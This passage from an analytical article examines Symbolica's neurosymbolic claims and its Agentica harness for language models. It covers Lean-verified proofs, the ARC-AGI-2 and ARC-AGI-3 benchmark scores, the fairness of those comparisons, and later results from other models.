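Symbolic programs can also work alongside neural networks. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at MIT, told Scientific American about a system in which a neural network recognises the objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A purely neural system needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's system needed a tenth as many to reach the same accuracy, and still reached 92% with a hundredth. Symbolica's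 claims needed this kind of evidence, although Mao's result comes from a narrow task whose concepts are easy to list.

Symbols can also stay outside the network, as tools. In the Program-Aided Language model, a language model turns a question into Python code, an ordinary computer runs the code, and the language model puts the result back into words. The interpreter needs no training, and it keeps working when a better language model replaces the old one. With a new architecture, developers have to train a model from scratch and then catch up with what existing models have already learned. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Training works by small adjustments, and a rule that a network either obeys or breaks doesn't show which adjustment would help. This is a serious difficulty for rules inside a network,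 but an external interpreter can avoid it because it isn't trained.

Sutton told the same journalist that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His opponents point to Stockfish, the best chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. But Sutton praised the program that beat Kasparov for searching such a tree, so the two sides partly disagree about what to call this method. Building in the rules of chess, which are exact and fit in a few pages, is very different from building in a grandmaster's opinions about good moves.

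### Proofs and programs

Symbolica calls program synthesis and theorem proving the narrow domain most likely to lead to general reasoning. Language models have since become very good at both. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

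In spring 2024, Symbolica's website listed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini among the models whose shared architecture gave them the same limitations. The proof is strong evidence against the claim that such models cannot reason. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data, and a single error could have invalidated the argument. Alpöge's guidance makes it hard to say how much Claude would have managed alone, but by Alpöge's account Claude was well ahead towards the end. A sceptic can still say that Claude doesn't reason as people do, but that is a weaker claim and can no longer be used to predict which problems the model will be unable to solve.

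Symbolic methods also played a large part in this. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

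Lean is also based on type theory, one of the two fields Symbolica says it applies. In Lean, a theorem is a type, and a proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes a pair and returns it swapped. Types in Lean can be far more specific than "takes a list and returns a list". A type can require a function to return the same elements in ascending order, and any function Lean accepts under that type will sort correctly. This provides the guarantee that the position paper's constraints didn't, without a special neural network. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

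Ordinary programming usually has weaker checks, but progress there has also been large. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. They ported about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. In a port like this, the old program shows what the new one should do, and the Rust compiler rejects code whose types don't fit together.

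An architecture with symbols inside it might still learn from fewer examples or cost less to run, since neither the Riemann proof nor the Bun project compared Claude with such a model. But it would have to outperform a language model paired with a proof checker or compiler that catches its errors. Symbolica writes that it has "not yet solved general purpose program synthesis" and that success is not guaranteed. It refers readers to Agentica for its first steps toward program synthesis, and Agentica relies on other companies' language models.

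## What the published results show

Symbolica has published benchmark results for Agentica but none for a model of its own. In the two main tests, Agentica ran language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule. The reported scores were much higher than the models' scores without Agentica. Whether the results support Symbolica's original idea depends on what caused the improvement.

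### A language model with a Python session

Agentica gives a language model a Python session that stays open throughout a task. The model writes code, the session runs it and returns the result, and the model bases its next step on that result. Variables persist between steps, so a large table can stay in memory while the model reads only the few values it needs.

Developers can put their own software into the session. In an example in Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode*, a developer gives the agent a connection to an outside data service, asks "How much have I spent this month?" and requires the answer to be a decimal number.

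The model can also start a sub-agent, a separate run of a language model, and give it a smaller job with the data it needs. This keeps each conversation short, which helps because language models tend to perform worse as a conversation gets longer. Symbolica credits this part of the design to Recursive Language Models, earlier work by Alex Zhang and colleagues.

### ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) treats this as program synthesis. The model writes a Python function, runs it on the example grids and compares the output with the correct answers. If the rule is to fill closed shapes with red, and the function also fills a shape with a gap in its outline, the mismatch shows the model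 what to fix before it submits an answer.

In February 2026 Symbolica tried this with three models on the 120 public tasks, allowing two attempts per task and up to nine sub-agents per attempt.

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 21.43 | 30% | $1.37 to $10.40 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 10.46 | 26% | $2.05 to $5.03 |
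| Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 6.25 | 30% | $3.81 to $6.94 |

Agentica added fewer points to models that scored higher on their own, partly because a model that already solves 79% of the tasks can gain at most 21 points. As a share of the tasks each model had failed, the gain was fairly steady. But a better model helped much more than the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). Opus 4.6 alone scored 29 points higher than Opus 4.5 with Agentica, at little more than a third of the cost. The true difference in cost was probably larger, because Symbolica calculated its $10.40 figure with a discount for reused input that it had not switched on.

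The baseline for GPT 5.2 is uncertain. The 59.81% score covers only 107 tasks, while Symbolica gives 53.33% for all 120. Both figures come to 64 solved tasks, so the lower one counts the other 13 tasks as unsolved. If those runs failed for technical reasons, 59.81% is probably the fairer baseline. If the model tried the tasks and failed, Agentica's gain was 17 points.

Most of the gain seems to come from letting the model run code. Symbolica cites a test by Chakravorty and colleagues in which GPT 5.2 scored 68.33% with a purpose-built Python session and no sub-agents. Agentica scored 70.27%. If both scores cover the full set of 120 tasks, the difference is about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Symbolica calls delegation a "key differentiating capability", but the models delegated little in these tests. Opus 4.5 gained the most, yet its average attempt used only 1.4 agents, including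 the first one.

These scores are unverified, but the public tasks are a reasonable guide to the withheld ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, says in its testing policy that the two sets are closely matched in difficulty and that it expects scores to agree within three points. The models may have been trained on some of the public tasks, though that could have raised the scores both with and without Agentica.

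### 36% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover the controls and the goal by experiment. The foundation made 25 games public and withheld 110, half for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and half for its competition.

The scoring rule in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), rewards players for needing few actions. Ten people tried each game, and the second-best of them sets the standard for each level. If that person needed h actions and the AI needed a, the AI's score for the level is

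min(1, h/a)².

Suppose the standard for a level is 20 actions. An AI that takes 20 or fewer scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a five-level game, an AI that matches the standard on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

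Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Agentica with Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the benchmark's public games, completing 113 of 182 levels and 7 of 25 games for $1,005. Symbolica compared this with a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, which cost $8,900.

Agentica completed 62% of the levels, but slow play and the extra weight on later levels lowered its score. Scores on individual games ranged from 97.60% on CN04 to 0.22% on BP35, and eight games accounted for about two thirds of the total score.

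The foundation stops its own tests of a level after five times the human number of actions. Symbolica's run apparently had no such limit, since Agentica took 3,962 actions on one level of the game TR87. The lack of a limit hardly affects the score, because a level completed in more than five times the human number of actions scores less than 4%, but it may have raised the number of levels completed.

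Delegation probably mattered more here than on ARC-AGI-2, because a single grid has 4,096 cells and a model that keeps every grid in its conversation soon fills its context window. The foundation's paper describes Symbolica's design as a top-level agent that doesn't play the game itself but sends sub-agents to play and return short written summaries.

### Were the games and the comparison fair?

Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News were sceptical. In the thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user modeless pointed out that the public games were for development and testing. The foundation described them in its paper as "materially easier" than the withheld games.

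That was a good reason for caution in March, but the foundation has since reversed its description. In its current policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects higher scores on the semi-private set, but it doesn't explain the change. One later result fits the original description better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test. It is therefore unclear whether Agentica would have done better or worse on the withheld games. Symbolica called Agentica's score "unverified", and no verified one has surfaced since.

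Public games also let developers tune a harness to the test. When another commenter raised this problem in the same discussion, sanxiyn replied that Symbolica had published its code, so anyone could check that it contained no stored answers. Symbolica had solved three of the games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, in a preview before the launch. At launch, Agentica averaged 34% on those three and 36% on the other 22. This gives some further reassurance that the harness didn't work only on games its developers had seen, though three games are a small sample.

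The comparison with Opus 4.6 alone was flawed. Symbolica's chart labels Opus's 0.25% as a public-set score, but the foundation's paper lists it as a semi-private one. The $8,900 cost presumably also covers the semi-private set, which has 55 games, compared with 25 in the public set. If so, Opus alone cost about $162 per game and Agentica about $40, a fourfold difference rather than the ninefold one between Symbolica's totals.

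Even so, a fair baseline would probably have been close to zero. A few weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the newer Opus 4.7 on some of the public games. Without a custom harness, it scored 0% on CN04 and CD82, 0.15% on AR25 and 2.04% on KA59. Agentica with the older Opus 4.6 had scored between 65% and 98% on the same four games. The foundation chose these games to illustrate how models fail, so they may exaggerate the difference, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the baseline.

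### Chollet's criticism

The most serious criticism came from François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI. According to lairv, Symbolica had said its harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

A user called cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of Agentica but not on the ARC project, answered that two pieces of software were involved. Agentica is general, and developers use it to connect a model to any program. The connection to a particular program, including instructions for using it well, is bound to be specific to that program. In cxdorn's view, the experiment tested how well a model could play when given a simple, efficient interface but no solutions.

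This is a good defence of Agentica as a product, but Chollet was right about the test. The foundation wants to know how a model handles tasks nobody has prepared it for, and writing prompts for these games does some of that preparation. Human help can raise scores a lot. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. But when it adapted OpenClaw, a general agent with memory and code execution, the score was 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Running code is therefore not enough to get a high score, and some of Agentica's score probably came from how Symbolica set it up for these games.

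The foundation's paper overstates its evidence against harnesses. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. The Duke team had built the harness around three other games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, so it worked on one unseen game and not the other. The foundation nevertheless called this "clear evidence" that harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Agentica similarly scored 69.21% on TR87 and almost nothing on BP35.

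Four months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave another reason why models did badly without a harness. The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 40 grids at most. When OpenAI switched on two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old messages, the public-set score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Agentica may have helped Opus partly in the same way, by giving it a better memory.

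In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allowed general features that every customer can use but ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". By that standard, Agentica would be acceptable without the ARC prompts, but Symbolica hasn't published a score for that version.

### Later scores

Models soon reached similar scores without a custom harness. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored a verified 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 and up to 90.4% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score is higher than Agentica's 85.28% from February.

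Other teams' harnesses had overtaken Agentica on the public games by then. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists self-reported scores of 99.0% for $400 from a coding agent called baseline1, 99.9% for $654 from Retrodict and 100% for $2,986 from Tycho. Better models were available by July, so these scores don't show how much better the harnesses were. The Duke team's simpler agent, which searches its game logs and runs Python scripts, is a closer comparison. Its leaderboard entry is dated March, with a score of 50.2%.

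ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported results on the semi-private set, whose games the public had never seen. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

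The foundation published its 2026 competition results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's memory features. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and the best ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 91.25%. Agentica's two scores are therefore no longer close to the best.

The basic idea behind Agentica has done better than Agentica's ranking suggests. Tufa Labs had also won the competition's first milestone prize, for the best open-source entry by the end of June. ARC Prize describes that entry as a small language model that plays by writing and running Python in a live session.

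### The connection to category theory

Every score Symbolica has published came from a transformer that another company trained, so the results can't show whether an architecture derived from category theory reasons better than a transformer or needs less data.

Symbolica links Agentica to category theory through types and composition, and the link is real. An agent that takes a database and returns a number resembles a map from one object to another, and a developer can feed its output to a second agent. But typed programming languages have worked this way for decades, and an answer of the right type can still be wrong.

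Agentica's type checks may prevent some errors in long tasks, as Symbolica says. Neither of Symbolica's results posts shows how much they help, because neither compares the same model on the same tasks with and without them. The posts also don't mention category theory. The session that Chakravorty and colleagues built did almost as well as Agentica on ARC-AGI-2, so any contribution from the theory was probably small there.

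ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for the games as it played. One of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. This supports Symbolica's view that symbols are useful for reasoning. But Astra wrote the symbols as ordinary text, which is evidence that a model does not need a special architecture to use them, at least for puzzles like these.

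Symbolica describes a separate architecture that isn't a language model, and this is still the direct test of its original idea. The company concedes that the work may not succeed, and no benchmark of the architecture has surfaced. Outsiders therefore have no results to judge it by, though the absence of results doesn't show that the work has failed, since a company may have commercial reasons to keep unfinished research private.

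The coding assistant that Symbolica planned for early 2025 hasn't surfaced either. Symbolica announced the Agentica developer kit on its blog in December 2025 and a test version of an agent builder on 19 March 2026. The builder's users describe a job in plain English, connect their tools and leave the agent working in the background. Symbolica charges 5% on top of the cost of running the underlying models, so its income from Agentica grows as customers use more of other companies' transformers. In March 2026, the ten most recently updated projects on Symbolica's GitHub page included code for Agentica and the ARC tests, but no model built by Symbolica. No new Symbolica product or benchmark result has surfaced since the ARC-AGI-3 post of 25 March.
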